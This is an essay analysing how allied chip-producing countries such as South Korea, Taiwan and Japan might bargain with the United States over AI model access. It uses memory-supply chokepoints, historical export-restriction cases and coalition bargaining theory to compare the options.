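Trade shares do not show how hard the goods are to replace. *Power and Interdependence* (Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, 1977) distinguishes a country's *sensitivity*, which is how much a disruption hurts before the country has had time to adjust, from its *vulnerability*, which is how much it still hurts afterwards. Two countries that each import a third of their oil are equally sensitive to an embargo, but the one with coal or oil of its own is less vulnerable. An American robot maker would be sensitive to losing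 Japanese gears but could find others within a year or two. Losing TSMC would leave American chip designers vulnerable for much longer.

A country can also have power because a network depends on a hub in its territory. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how states use such hubs to spy on others or cut them off. In 2012, for instance, the European Union made SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnect Iranian banks. In the AI supply chain, a *chokepoint* is a stage of production with few suppliers and no quick substitute, such as the advanced chipmaking done at TSMC's plants. Farrell and Newman stress that to use a hub, a state also needs laws and agencies that let it tell the company running the hub what to do.

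### What a host could do

*Hold-out* means refusing to agree or to expand capacity until the terms improve. *Defection* means that a host shifts its supply or political alignment to the leader's rival. A government could also make several moves between these two and adjust them week by week.

| Move | Can the government order it? | Cost to the host | How soon it hurts the leader | Is the threat believable? |
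|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out on new capacity | Partly, through permits, land, electricity and subsidies | Lost future sales | One to three years | Yes |
| Higher prices | Only through an export tax | Little in a shortage | At the next contract | Yes, prices are already soaring |
| Other customers first | Informally, or by law in an emergency | Broken contracts and lost goodwill | Weeks to months | Yes, on a small scale |
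| Export licensing | Yes | Small, unless it refuses licences | As soon as approvals slow down | Yes |
| Full stop | Yes | Very high | Three months or so for AI chips | Only in an extreme crisis |
| Neutrality between the leader and China | Yes | Weaker protection and access | Slowly | In part |
| Defection to China | Only partly, since American rules block many sales | Enormous | Months to years | Hardly |

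Memory makers have already raised their prices about as much as a government could want. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that revenue from DRAM, the working memory in computers, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose about 4%. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026) estimated that memory would account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

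Higher prices bring in money but not model access or missiles. An export tax would give the South Korean government more of that money and might not cost the United States much. If memory makers already charge as much as buyers will pay, most of the tax would come out of Samsung's and SK Hynix's profits.

Companies also favour some customers over others without any government telling them to. *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) describes how memory makers moved production to HBM, which left buyers of ordinary DRAM short. The same production lines make both. South Korea could therefore withhold HBM and lose less money than the price of HBM suggests, because its companies could switch the lines back to ordinary DRAM, which is also scarce. The switch would take some months, and the companies would have to explain it to the HBM customers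 they had let down.

Licensing is the most flexible tool because a government that requires a permit for each shipment can approve it in a day, ask for more paperwork or refuse. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have laws that allow this for sensitive goods, and South Korea's Foreign Trade Act also lets the trade minister restrict trade with a country that discriminates against Korean goods. World trade rules generally forbid export restrictions but make a broad exception for national security.

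Stopping all chip exports would be far more drastic, because South Korea would lose half of its export income. Its chip exports were worth $63 billion in November. SK Hynix has also promised more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to customers under long-term agreements (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). A government order might excuse the company from its contracts, but customers would still take the stoppage into account when choosing their next supplier.

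### Two cut-offs, month by month

If South Korea stopped exporting HBM on the same day that the United States cut South Koreans off from American AI models, American data centres would lose nothing that day, because the memory in their chips is already installed. South Korean companies would lose access to the models within hours, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

How long the United States could keep building AI chips depends on stocks, which are low. Samsung had about six weeks' supply of DRAM in January, compared with the usual 10 to 12, according to TrendForce (2026). SK Hynix had about four weeks' supply in February, according to fnnews (2026). DRAM makers' stocks were still at historic lows in September, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

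Even these stocks would not help American customers, since they belong to the companies that had stopped exporting. The customers would have only the memory already delivered and the chips and servers already in production. Nvidia has $390 billion of commitments to suppliers (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). That equals about ten months of its revenue, but commitments to buy memory would not provide any once exports had stopped.

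The table assumes that the United States had planned to double its computing power over the year and that deliveries and work in progress last three months. After that, Micron is the only supplier of HBM and provides 18% of the planned amount, based on its recent market share.

| Time since the cut-off | South Korean HBM stops | American models stop |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Installed chips run normally | Chatbots, coding agents and software that relies on the models fail |
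| One month | Chipmakers use up deliveries, and computing power is on schedule | Companies with their own chips have moved urgent work to open-weight models |
| Three months | Supplies run out | Most work has resumed, on models some months older |
| Six months | Computing power is 13% below plan | The harm depends mainly on how far the substitutes lag |
| Twelve months | Computing power is 33% below plan | The harm is small at today's growth rates but severe in an industrial explosion |

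If computing power starts at 100, it reaches 119 after three months, as planned. The plan called for another 81 by the end of the year, but Micron's memory is enough for only 15, so the total is 134 instead of 200. The United States would have reached 134 in the fifth month of its original plan, so it ends the year seven months behind.

It could stretch the remaining memory a little. SK Hynix said in October that some customers were switching from 12-layer to eight-layer HBM stacks to build more AI chips from a limited supply, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배*. In the example, the same switch would raise the year-end figure from 134 to about 141, though each chip might have less memory. Micron is American, but it has made its HBM mainly in Japan and Taiwan, so its supply would also depend on the goodwill of other host countries.

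In Keohane and Nye's terms, South Korea would be more sensitive, because a cutoff would hurt it sooner, and the United States more vulnerable, because it would take longer to adapt. South Korea could not stockpile a model's answers, but it could store model weights and buy chips in advance. Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply more than 260,000 AI chips to the South Korean government and companies, and those already installed would keep running. The United States would need years to build new memory plants.

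But South Korea would suffer first, and would be under pressure to settle during the three months before its measure began to work. Financial markets might shorten that wait, since investors would sell Nvidia's shares long before the company ran out of memory chips.

Whether a halt is worth trying depends on how long it would have to last. Suppose withholding HBM costs South Korea $10 billion a month and the United States would give way after four months, by which time South Korea would have lost $40 billion. If South Korea sees only a one in four chance that the United States will give way at all, the concession would have to be worth more than $160 billion to justify the halt. If it could recover most of its lost sales by making ordinary DRAM, so that the halt cost only $3 billion a month, that threshold would fall to $48 billion. These sums leave out American retaliation, which could easily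 be the largest cost.

### Japan's chip chemicals

In July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide to South Korea. These materials are used to make chips and displays, and Japanese companies made most of the world's supply. Japan's government said it was worried about South Korea's export controls, but the measure followed South Korean court rulings that Japanese companies must compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted export destinations.

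South Korea's chip plants kept running. Japan approved its first photoresist shipment within about five weeks. Samsung and SK Hynix bought from other countries, used their stocks and helped Korean suppliers expand. Imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than four fifths between 2018 and 2020. Photoresist was harder to make, and South Korea continued to buy most of it from Japan.

The measure also provoked a political backlash. South Koreans boycotted Japanese beer and cars, and their government announced that it would end an intelligence-sharing agreement with Japan, but backed down under American pressure.

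Japan lifted the licensing rule in March 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed paying the victims through a Korean foundation. Japan got much of what it wanted, but only after almost four years and a change of government in South Korea. The new president also wanted closer ties with Japan because of North Korea, so the restrictions on chemicals probably had little influence on the proposal.

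The case supports the view that a supply threat speeds up replacement, but mainly for goods that are fairly easy to replace. Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride lost a market they had held for decades, while photoresist makers kept most of theirs. HBM is more like photoresist. Japan never actually cut off supply, so we can't infer from this case what a complete halt would have achieved.

### Taiwan's chips for South Africa

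On 23 September 2025 Taiwan announced that companies would need permission to export 47 products, including integrated circuits and memory, to South Africa. South Africa had been pressing Taiwan to move its representative office out of Pretoria, the administrative capital, and had downgraded the office's status. Two days later Taiwan suspended the plan, saying South Africa had asked for talks, and the rule never took effect.

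Taiwan had shown that its government could legally restrict chip exports to put diplomatic pressure on another country, and could do so within days. It risked little by threatening South Africa, which buys few Taiwanese chips and does not protect the island. Because South Africa buys so few, the restrictions could also do only limited damage. South Africa could have bought chips through distributors in other countries, and its officials pointed out that it supplies platinum-group metals that the chip industry needs. The threat led to talks, but South Africa had not withdrawn its demand when Taiwan suspended the plan.

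If Taiwan made the same threat against the United States, withholding its product would give it much more leverage, but it would also have far more to lose. Its officials have presented their chips as a reason for friendship, and little in the South African case suggests they would change that approach.

### Chip machines for China

The Netherlands and Japan have gone much further in restricting exports, but at America's request. Since 2019, the Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping its most advanced machines to China, under American pressure. The United States imposed broad controls in October 2022 and wanted both allies to follow. Japan's limits on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023, and Dutch limits on some older ASML machines followed in September.

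Park notes that the Japanese decision was controversial in Tokyo, where some officials and business leaders feared provoking China and losing Chinese customers. In the short run, though, the delay between the announcement and the start of the controls increased sales to China. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, partly because Chinese companies bought what they could before the limits took effect. A host that announced a future HBM restriction would give American companies the same chance to stock up, although today's shortage would leave them little to buy.

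The Netherlands and Japan gave way to American pressure to restrict exports of chipmaking machines, but they chose which machines to restrict and kept the power to grant licences. When the United States extended its rules on foreign-made chip equipment in December 2024, it exempted both countries because they had their own export controls. It did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan.

Park argues that the United States cannot do much to slow China's progress in chips without its allies, and that it should compensate them for the uneven costs. Manufacturing allies could therefore make their help with the next round of controls on China conditional on AI access or lower tariffs, without withholding anything from American customers.

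### American technology inside the plants

American law restricts whom many factories in other countries can sell to. The Commerce Department's *foreign direct product rules* apply to some goods made abroad if American technology went into them or the machines that made them. In 2020 the United States used such a rule to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, then TSMC's second-largest customer. Since December 2024 it has also controlled sales of advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, wherever the memory is made.

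These rules limit an ally's ability to change sides much more than its ability to delay or cut supply. They can bar SK Hynix from selling HBM to China, but they cannot make it sell to Nvidia. The United States could still retaliate by withholding the machines, spare parts and design software that Korean and Taiwanese plants need. A chip plant can run for a while without new machines, but it needs regular maintenance and parts. Each side could therefore slowly shut down the other's production, but in doing so the United States would also destroy the supply it was trying to restore.

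Brookings lists other ways the United States might respond even to allies that only pooled their AI efforts. It could attach conditions to sales of AI chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use its security relationships to discourage them, or apply its national-security tariffs on semiconductors. Brookings advises the allies to prepare with stockpiles, alternative suppliers and software they can move between clouds.

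It also argues that the allies should not use their industrial positions to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid, and that their importance should instead make both sides more careful. This is sensible advice as long as the United States is careful too, but it is less convincing after a cut-off like the one in June, which happened despite the importance of Samsung and SK Hynix. A host that has ruled out using its leverage gives the leader less reason for restraint than a host that would only prefer not to use it.

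### Shareholders, protectors and China

Even a government with the necessary laws has to deal with companies that do not want to be used to put pressure on another country. In 2025 foreign investors owned about half of Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix and around 70% of TSMC. South Korea amended its company law that year so that directors have a duty to shareholders as well as to the company. A director who gave up billions of dollars in sales at an official's informal request might therefore face a lawsuit. A formal order would solve that problem, but it would also make the government's responsibility obvious.

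The companies' American plants are another restraint, since the US government could tax or regulate them more heavily. Losing American protection would be a greater danger, especially for Taiwan.

China can also punish a host. Its 2025 export controls on rare earths won tariff concessions from the United States, so a smaller country has good reason to fear them. That autumn, the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. The chips were simple and cheap, but carmakers in several countries soon had to cut or stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order over Nexperia in November, about seven weeks after issuing it.

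The Nexperia case also shows that supply threats can work quickly when the buyer has no stocks and the goods are a small but necessary part of something expensive. HBM is necessary but expensive, so it meets the second condition only in part. The main difference between China's position and the allies' is that China did not depend on the Netherlands for its defence.

### Could a host change sides?

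Switching fully to China's side is the least believable threat. Taiwan would be siding with a government that claims it as its own territory. Japan has a territorial dispute with China and relies on the United States for defence against it. The threat is less far-fetched for South Korea, because China buys more of its exports than the United States does, but American rules would stop South Korea from selling China the memory that matters most for AI.

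China is also a less attractive customer than its size suggests, because Chinese companies have less use for Korean memory when they cannot get American processors. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies have sharply reduced their 2027 orders for storage drives, partly because they cannot get enough AI chips to go with them. Some also cut their orders for server DRAM, and North American buyers took the supply they gave up.

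China is also building up its own memory makers. Yangtze Memory had 14% of world shipments of NAND, the memory used for storage, in the second quarter of 2026, ranking third behind Samsung and SK Hynix. A South Korean company that moved its business to China might be training the competitors that will replace it there too. A deal with China is currently worth less to South Korea than its deal with the United States, so in bargaining theory this outside option alone should not improve South Korea's terms.

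Neutrality is easier to imagine. A neutral host would keep supplying American companies but also sell China whatever the law allowed and stop joining new American controls. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht worries that allies could move toward neutrality by closing their markets to American models or concentrating on their own. Leicht thinks both sides would be worse off than if each did what it was good at.

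But a small move towards neutrality could be useful to a host because it falls far short of a break. South Korea, for example, could refuse to restrict sales to China of one more type of older memory, and point out that the United States sells Nvidia's H200 there. American officials would find this harder to punish than an HBM embargo. They might still threaten tariffs, and China might take the concession without offering anything in return.

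### Slowing down without making a threat

A country in a close AI race might suffer from delays too small for anyone to call an embargo. Suppose again that the United States plans to double its computing power in a year and South Korea supplies 82% of the HBM. If South Korea delivers 10% less than planned, US computing power grows by about 92% instead of 100%, which puts the United States about three weeks behind schedule. That is almost a quarter of a three-month lead over a rival, though the same delay would hardly matter in an ordinary industry.

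South Korea could lose almost nothing by cutting its HBM supply slightly. SK Hynix's customers are asking for more than twice as much HBM as it can supply, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026). A slightly smaller supply might therefore sell at a higher price.

The government could slow expansion without giving anyone an order, by taking longer to issue a building permit or connect a power line. Such delays would be hard to notice because memory makers already have many commercial reasons for delay. They are cautious about building too much because past booms ended in gluts. SK Hynix plans to build the shells of its new plants faster but open their clean rooms in stages and install equipment according to demand. PC Gamer's *Memory crisis and sky high DRAM prices could run past 2028* reports that Samsung has also promised to minimise the risk of oversupply,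 even though it could fill only 70% of its DRAM orders at the time. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said that leading makers' DRAM supply would shrink by 30% to 50% over the following two to three quarters.

But if secrecy leads American officials to think the shortage is an ordinary one, they have no reason to offer South Korea anything to end it. They may just subsidise Micron. To gain from the delay, South Korea would have to hint that a better agreement could shorten it, and the hint might leak. The United States could also investigate. In 2021 its Commerce Department asked chipmakers, including Samsung and TSMC, for information about their stocks, orders and customers.

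An open offer might therefore work better than a hidden delay. South Korea could promise faster permits, more electricity and extra HBM capacity for American customers in return for guaranteed model access. If the United States refused, South Korea would continue at its ordinary pace. The United States would lose the same few weeks or months, but South Korea would not have broken a contract or threatened an ally. This is still hold-out, and it suits South Korea because it needs to avoid a quarrel with the United States.

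A promise to build faster gives South Korea leverage only while extra memory capacity is valuable. SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 and Samsung through 2028, but both benefit when customers believe this and sign long contracts. TrendForce expects memory prices to stabilise in 2027 and fall in 2028 (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). If TrendForce is right, South Korea has about a year in which the promise would be worth much to the United States.

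## Whether the manufacturing allies would do better together

The AI buildout needs South Korea's memory chips, Taiwan's processors, Japan's materials and the Netherlands' chipmaking machines. So far these countries have mostly bargained with the United States separately. Whether they would gain by bargaining together depends largely on whether the United States could replace one of them with another.

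### Substitutes and complements

Two hosts are *substitutes* if either can supply what the leader needs, like two makers of the same memory chip. They are *complements* if the leader needs something different from each, like a maker of memory and a maker of processors. *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) models two groups of workers who bargain with the same firm. In the model, the groups form a joint union if they are substitutes and separate unions if they are complements.

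The *Shapley value*, a formula for dividing what a group produces, helps explain why. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as what a party can expect to add to a coalition formed at random. It is the average of what the party adds when it joins, taken over all the orders in which the parties could join one by one.

Suppose a leader and two hosts can create a surplus of 100, which takes the leader and at least one host. Each party's share is the average of what it adds across the six orders in which the three could join. The leader adds 100 when it joins second or third, which happens in four of the six orders, so it gets 66.7. A host adds 100 only when it joins second, right after the leader, which happens in one order, so each host gets 16.7. If the hosts bargain as one, there are only two parties and each needs the other, so the hosts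 together get 50 instead of 33.3.

If both hosts are indispensable, the last party to join adds the whole 100. Each of the three parties is last in two of the six possible orders, and so gets 33.3. The two hosts get 66.7 in total, but would get 50 if they bargained as one.

*Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024) gives the formula for the cases in between. If the leader and one host can create *Y* without the other host, the leader gets 33.3 + *Y*/3 and each host gets 33.3 − *Y*/6.

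| Surplus with only one host (*Y*) | Leader's share | Each host's share | Hosts' total if separate | Hosts' total if they bargain as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (either will do) | 66.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 50 |
| 50 (their contributions add up) | 50 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 (both indispensable) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 50 |

The hosts therefore gain by joining forces if one alone could provide more than half of the surplus. In the middle row, joining forces makes no difference. *Disjointly and jointly productive players and the Shapley value* (Besner, 2021) proves this result for any parties whose contributions simply add up. *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal, 2003) gives a more general rule that two parties gain by merging if the presence of the others makes the two less complementary to each other.

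In today's shortage, Samsung and SK Hynix are closer to the middle row than to substitutes, because American customers want all the HBM that both can make and would lose a company's whole output if it stopped selling to them. The two would gain more from bargaining together in a glut, when buyers could do without one of them. They could not legally fix prices, and both pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to doing so for ordinary memory. The South Korean government could bargain for both, but to cover nearly all HBM it would also need Japan and Taiwan to join, since Micron has made most of its supply there.

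### The joint-bargaining paradox

The economist John Harsanyi described the loss in the bottom row, now known as the *joint-bargaining paradox*, in 1977. According to Besner, Harsanyi noted that in simple bargaining the loss arises under every rule that divides the whole surplus and treats identical parties alike. Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues later argued that it arises because parties who merge exchange several "rights to talk" for one.

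The paradox is a good reason to doubt that Taiwan and South Korea would gain by appointing a joint negotiator, but weak evidence that they would lose a quarter of their income. The same reasoning can give implausible results. Suppose the leader needs only one host, so the two get 50 each. If that host gave a neighbour with no factories a veto over its exports, all three would count as indispensable, and the two allies would get 66.7 between them. Negotiators do sometimes gain by pointing to a parliament that has to approve the deal, but the United States would hardly give a third of the surplus to a country with nothing to sell.

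The allies might avoid the loss by coordinating without merging. Vidal-Puga's *The Harsanyi paradox and the 'right to talk' in bargaining among coalitions* models coalitions whose members keep their own chances to make proposals, and the paradox disappears in the example it examines. Host governments could similarly agree on minimum terms but send their own negotiators.

People also divide gains more equally than the formula predicts. Lu and Stancsics had 144 students in Zurich bargain in groups of three, with five minutes of open chat to divide up to 100 points. In one version, a strong player could make 90 points with either of two weak players. The Shapley value gives the strong player 63 points, but strong players averaged about 41, and equal splits were the most common result. The strong players got high payoffs only by leaving one of the weak players out.

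Lu and Stancsics also describe a 1977 experiment by Keith Murnighan and Alvin Roth in which the weak players were perfect substitutes. The results were close to the Shapley value, but the strong player got less when the players could communicate more. Host governments might therefore gain just by telling each other what the United States had offered them. The effect could be smaller for governments, because the players were students, who are more likely to accept an equal split out of fairness.

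### Copper, zinc and AI chips

The Shapley calculation assumes that the parties always produce the full 100. But makers of complements can reduce the total by each charging too much. In 1838 the French mathematician Augustin Cournot, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (reprinted 2008), imagined that one company sold all the copper and another all the zinc, and that people used these metals only to make brass. When either company raises its price, it ignores the sales the other loses. Brass therefore costs more than it would if a single company sold both metals.

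Suppose Taiwan sells a processor and South Korea sells the memory that goes with it, both made at negligible cost. American companies would take 120,000 pairs if they were free, and 1,000 fewer for every $1,000 added to the price. If the two countries set one price together, they would charge $60,000 a pair, sell 60,000 pairs and earn $3.6 billion. If each set its own price, each would charge $40,000 for its part, so a pair would cost $80,000. They would then sell only 40,000 pairs and earn $3.2 billion between them.

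Neither would gain by cutting its price alone. If Taiwan halved its price, its income would fall from $1.6 billion to $1.2 billion, while South Korea's would rise to $2.4 billion. If they set prices together, both could earn more, and the United States would get 50% more chips at three quarters of the price. European merger guidelines recognise this "Cournot effect", as Salinger (2008) notes in *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot*. The United States would therefore have little reason to break up such a pool.

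But Cournot also considered sellers who cannot make enough to meet demand at those prices, which is closer to today's shortage. In that case, capacity determines the combined price, and the theory doesn't settle how the sellers divide it. Joint pricing would not produce more chips, and Taiwan and South Korea would be competing for the same money. The more the big cloud companies spend on memory, the less they have left for Taiwan's processors.

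### Rewarding the first to sign

The leader can also try to break up a pool. Suppose two hosts that are substitutes agree to bargain as one and expect 25 each. The leader could offer one of them 30 to be its only supplier. The leader would then keep 70 instead of 50, and the other host would get nothing. The leader could offer up to 50 without being worse off, so a host could gain up to 25 by leaving. The pool is therefore safe only if a member that left would also lose more than 25, the size of its entire share.

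If the hosts cannot stay united, the leader may not have to concede much. *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers* (Abreu and Manea, 2024) analyses a seller that bargains with several buyers one at a time and can leave some out. If the leader is the seller of AI access and needs only one of two equally good hosts as a buyer, the paper's formula gives the leader the full 100, compared with 66.7 under the Shapley value.

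Mistrust can break up a pool even without a bribe. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) studies such tactics partly through the *stag hunt*, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but each player has a safer choice. Suppose a host gets 25 if every member holds out, nothing if it holds out but another member doesn't, and a certain 16.7 if it makes a separate deal. It should hold out only if it thinks there is at least a two in three chance that all the others will. If each of the others is 90% likely to hold out, that chance is 73% with three other members but only 66% with four. Adding a fifth member could therefore break up a pool that might have held with four.

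Plaintiffs suing the same defendant face a similar problem. *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement* (Spier and Che, 2008) shows that when going to court has fixed costs, a defendant can settle with many plaintiffs for less than their claims are jointly worth. The plaintiffs do worse if there are more of them or if the defendant makes its offers one after another.

Makers of complements are harder to divide because the leader still needs all of them. To divide them, it would have to reward or punish them by other means, such as tariffs or military protection. Pools of these makers are therefore the hardest to break up, but they also do the least to raise the hosts' share.

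The United States reached its recent trade agreements with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan separately. The chip-tariff clause in South Korea's agreement offers some protection against being played off against Taiwan, because if the United States gave Taiwan a better rate, it might have to give South Korea the same one. That discourages favouritism, but it could also make the United States less willing to give Taiwan any concession.

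### Trading chokepoints for model access

The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models prompted proposals for joint action. The Substack writer guywj suggests in *The Future's Not Set* that allies pool their chokepoints and ask for access to frontier models in return. The proposed members, taken from an Economist article by Judith Dada, would contribute Dutch lithography machines, South Korean high-bandwidth memory, Japanese chip equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British talent.

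guywj admits that ASML, the strongest chokepoint in Europe, gave the Netherlands almost no leverage in the talks on export controls. The United States could retaliate through security, finance and trade, so having ASML only attracted more pressure. The hope is that a group could withstand retaliation that would overwhelm a single country.

Mutual defense against threats is a better argument for pooling than a larger share of the surplus, since most of the proposed members are complements. In the earlier tariff example, the leader improved its terms by threatening a measure that would cost the host 10 units and itself only 2. Suppose four other allies promised to impose a further cost of 2 each on the leader if it carried out the measure. Both sides would then lose 10, and the threat would no longer improve the leader's terms. But the four would have to accept losses to protect the fifth,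 and the leader could offer each of them an exemption.

The list also leaves out Taiwan, which makes the processors. If the Netherlands and Japan withheld machines and materials, they would hurt TSMC, a company in another allied country, before its American customers. Canadian energy and British talent are useful, but the United States has other sources of both. A smaller pool of allies with goods that are harder to replace would probably be stronger.

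guywj argues that the plan would at worst be a cheap trial run for something more ambitious. It would certainly cost little to set up. A failed threat could be expensive, though, if it provoked tariffs or persuaded the United States to replace its suppliers sooner.

### A frontier model of their own

The more ambitious plan is for the allies to build a frontier model together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposed a partnership of mid-sized economies because none of them alone could overcome American control of about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates what it would take to succeed.

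Leicht roughly estimates that the project would cost $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for roughly 3 million Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them, which would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. Staff would cost about $65 billion, since the project would have to hire researchers away from American companies. Another $80 billion would go on energy subsidies, payments to regions with data centres and other measures to keep voters' support. Leicht thinks the project might have a frontier model about two years after launch.

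The allies have the money for the project. Japan and South Korea have together pledged $900 billion for investment and shipbuilding under their trade agreements with the United States, although they expect to get much of it back. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht says the allied democracies could afford the project between them, but probably no treasury would be happy to pay its share. Even $125 billion a year is less than a fifth of the $700 billion that Brookings expects five American companies to invest in 2026.

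The United States could also refuse to sell the chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the allies would respond by withholding lithography machines, raw materials and, if South Korea joined, memory. The demand is modest, because the United States would only have to let Nvidia keep selling. Nvidia would have a strong interest in agreeing, since it needs the allies' supplies as well as their orders.

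Leicht doubts that Japan, South Korea or Britain would reliably join, and would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia. Without Japan and South Korea, the shield would lack memory chips and many chip materials. If they joined, the United States would have more members to tempt away, for instance by offering data centres or an exemption from export controls. Leicht would therefore have members commit most of their money and staff in advance, with no way to take them back by leaving. This would provide the strong deterrent to leaving that the shield needs, but it would also make governments more reluctant to join.

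The project would leave its host with less leverage for other demands. If South Korea threatened to withhold memory to protect the project's chip supply, it could not easily make the same threat to get better access to American models. Leicht sees no value in a project that ends up a few months behind the frontier, and concludes that none of this will happen.

### Modular sovereignty

In September 2026 Brookings proposed a more limited plan called "modular sovereignty". Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing. Each country would still control how it used the results. The group would concentrate on critical systems such as hospitals and railways.

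The most original part of the plan is using public purchasing to create demand for the shared systems. Public authorities in the European Union buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Committing 1% of that would provide €20 billion a year, while the Union and its members have offered up to €10 billion for large AI data centres. Companies could borrow against the promised orders, as Airbus did with its first aircraft. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that produced years of standards work but no real competitor to the American companies.

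Members would receive access in proportion to what they contributed, and a large majority could approve major spending, so no single country could block it. Members could still make their own deals with American or Chinese companies. A country that stopped contributing would lose its subsidised computing power and its access to the other members' public contracts. These are useful incentives to stay, though probably small compared with American tariffs or military protection.

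Brookings opposes using supply as pressure, but the plan could still improve the hosts' terms by increasing what they could produce without a deal. In the earlier example, the host could produce 10 units alone and gets 25 from the deal. If shared systems raised the 10 to 16, it would get 28 from the deal without threatening anyone.

The plan's main weaknesses are its cost and how long it would take. It would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most likely European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings would build on, plans a general model for around 2028 and one for robots around 2030. That may be soon enough for hospitals and railways, but if an industrial explosion began before then, the hosts would have little to fall back on.

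### Adopting AI instead of building it

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball 2026), a paper for the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that countries without frontier developers should stop trying to win a race they have already lost. They could still lead in using AI well in their governments and economies. To do so, they would need durable access to foreign models and a position in the AI economy that others cannot easily take over. They would also have to support citizens if income shifted from workers to owners, and from their economies to the countries that build AI.

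A host can begin this without waiting for its neighbours. It would become more dependent on American models, but it might still be better off. Suppose better use of AI raises the joint output in the example from 100 to 130, but the host's factories come to rely on it so heavily that they would produce nothing alone. The surplus is then 70, and the host gets 35 instead of 25, because the gains are large enough to make up for the smaller share of them that dependence leaves it.

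The example assumes that the American models stay available. If the United States cut them off for long, the host would be worse off than if it had never adopted them. A shared fallback would therefore make adoption less risky.

### Rivals with separate ties to Washington

Any joint plan would be hardest to arrange among the three Asian hosts. If Taiwan withheld processors, American customers would turn to Samsung, which has long wanted a larger share of TSMC's business. Japan is paying for Rapidus to compete with both companies. If South Korea withheld HBM, Micron's plants in Japan and Taiwan would gain sales. Each government would have to stop its own companies from profiting when another host withheld supplies.

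The manufacturing allies also have reason to distrust each other. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Siyi Liu (2026) argues for small groups of countries with complementary strengths, but says Japan's 2019 export restrictions on chip chemicals for South Korea fractured a regional supply chain. Brookings notes that the two countries still have concerns about trust and technology transfer.

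Taiwan is even harder to include. Japan and South Korea do not formally recognise it, and China would object to any joint institution that treated it as a state. The United States made the best-known attempt to bring all three together on chips when it proposed a "Chip 4" group in 2022. Officials from the four held a video meeting in February 2023. South Korea was cautious about joining because it feared China's reaction.

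All three also rely on the United States for protection, and each values that relationship more than its ties with the other two. The draft Pax Silica letter, which warned against "duplicative" initiatives, gave them another reason to be careful. Brookings observed in September that American-led groups remained the default because these countries had not built a framework of their own.

In November Japan and South Korea acted together in the San Francisco Declaration, but the United States led that too. Since 2022 the European Union has had a separate digital partnership with each country, covering chips among other subjects. These partnerships could support shared research or warnings of shortages without a new institution, although they do not include Taiwan.

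A promise not to undercut each other would be easier to agree on than a joint embargo. Japan and South Korea could each ask the United States for access to AI models no worse than it gives any other ally, as South Korea already did for chip tariffs. Neither would have to withhold anything or trust the other to do so, and the United States would find it harder to reward one for abandoning the other.
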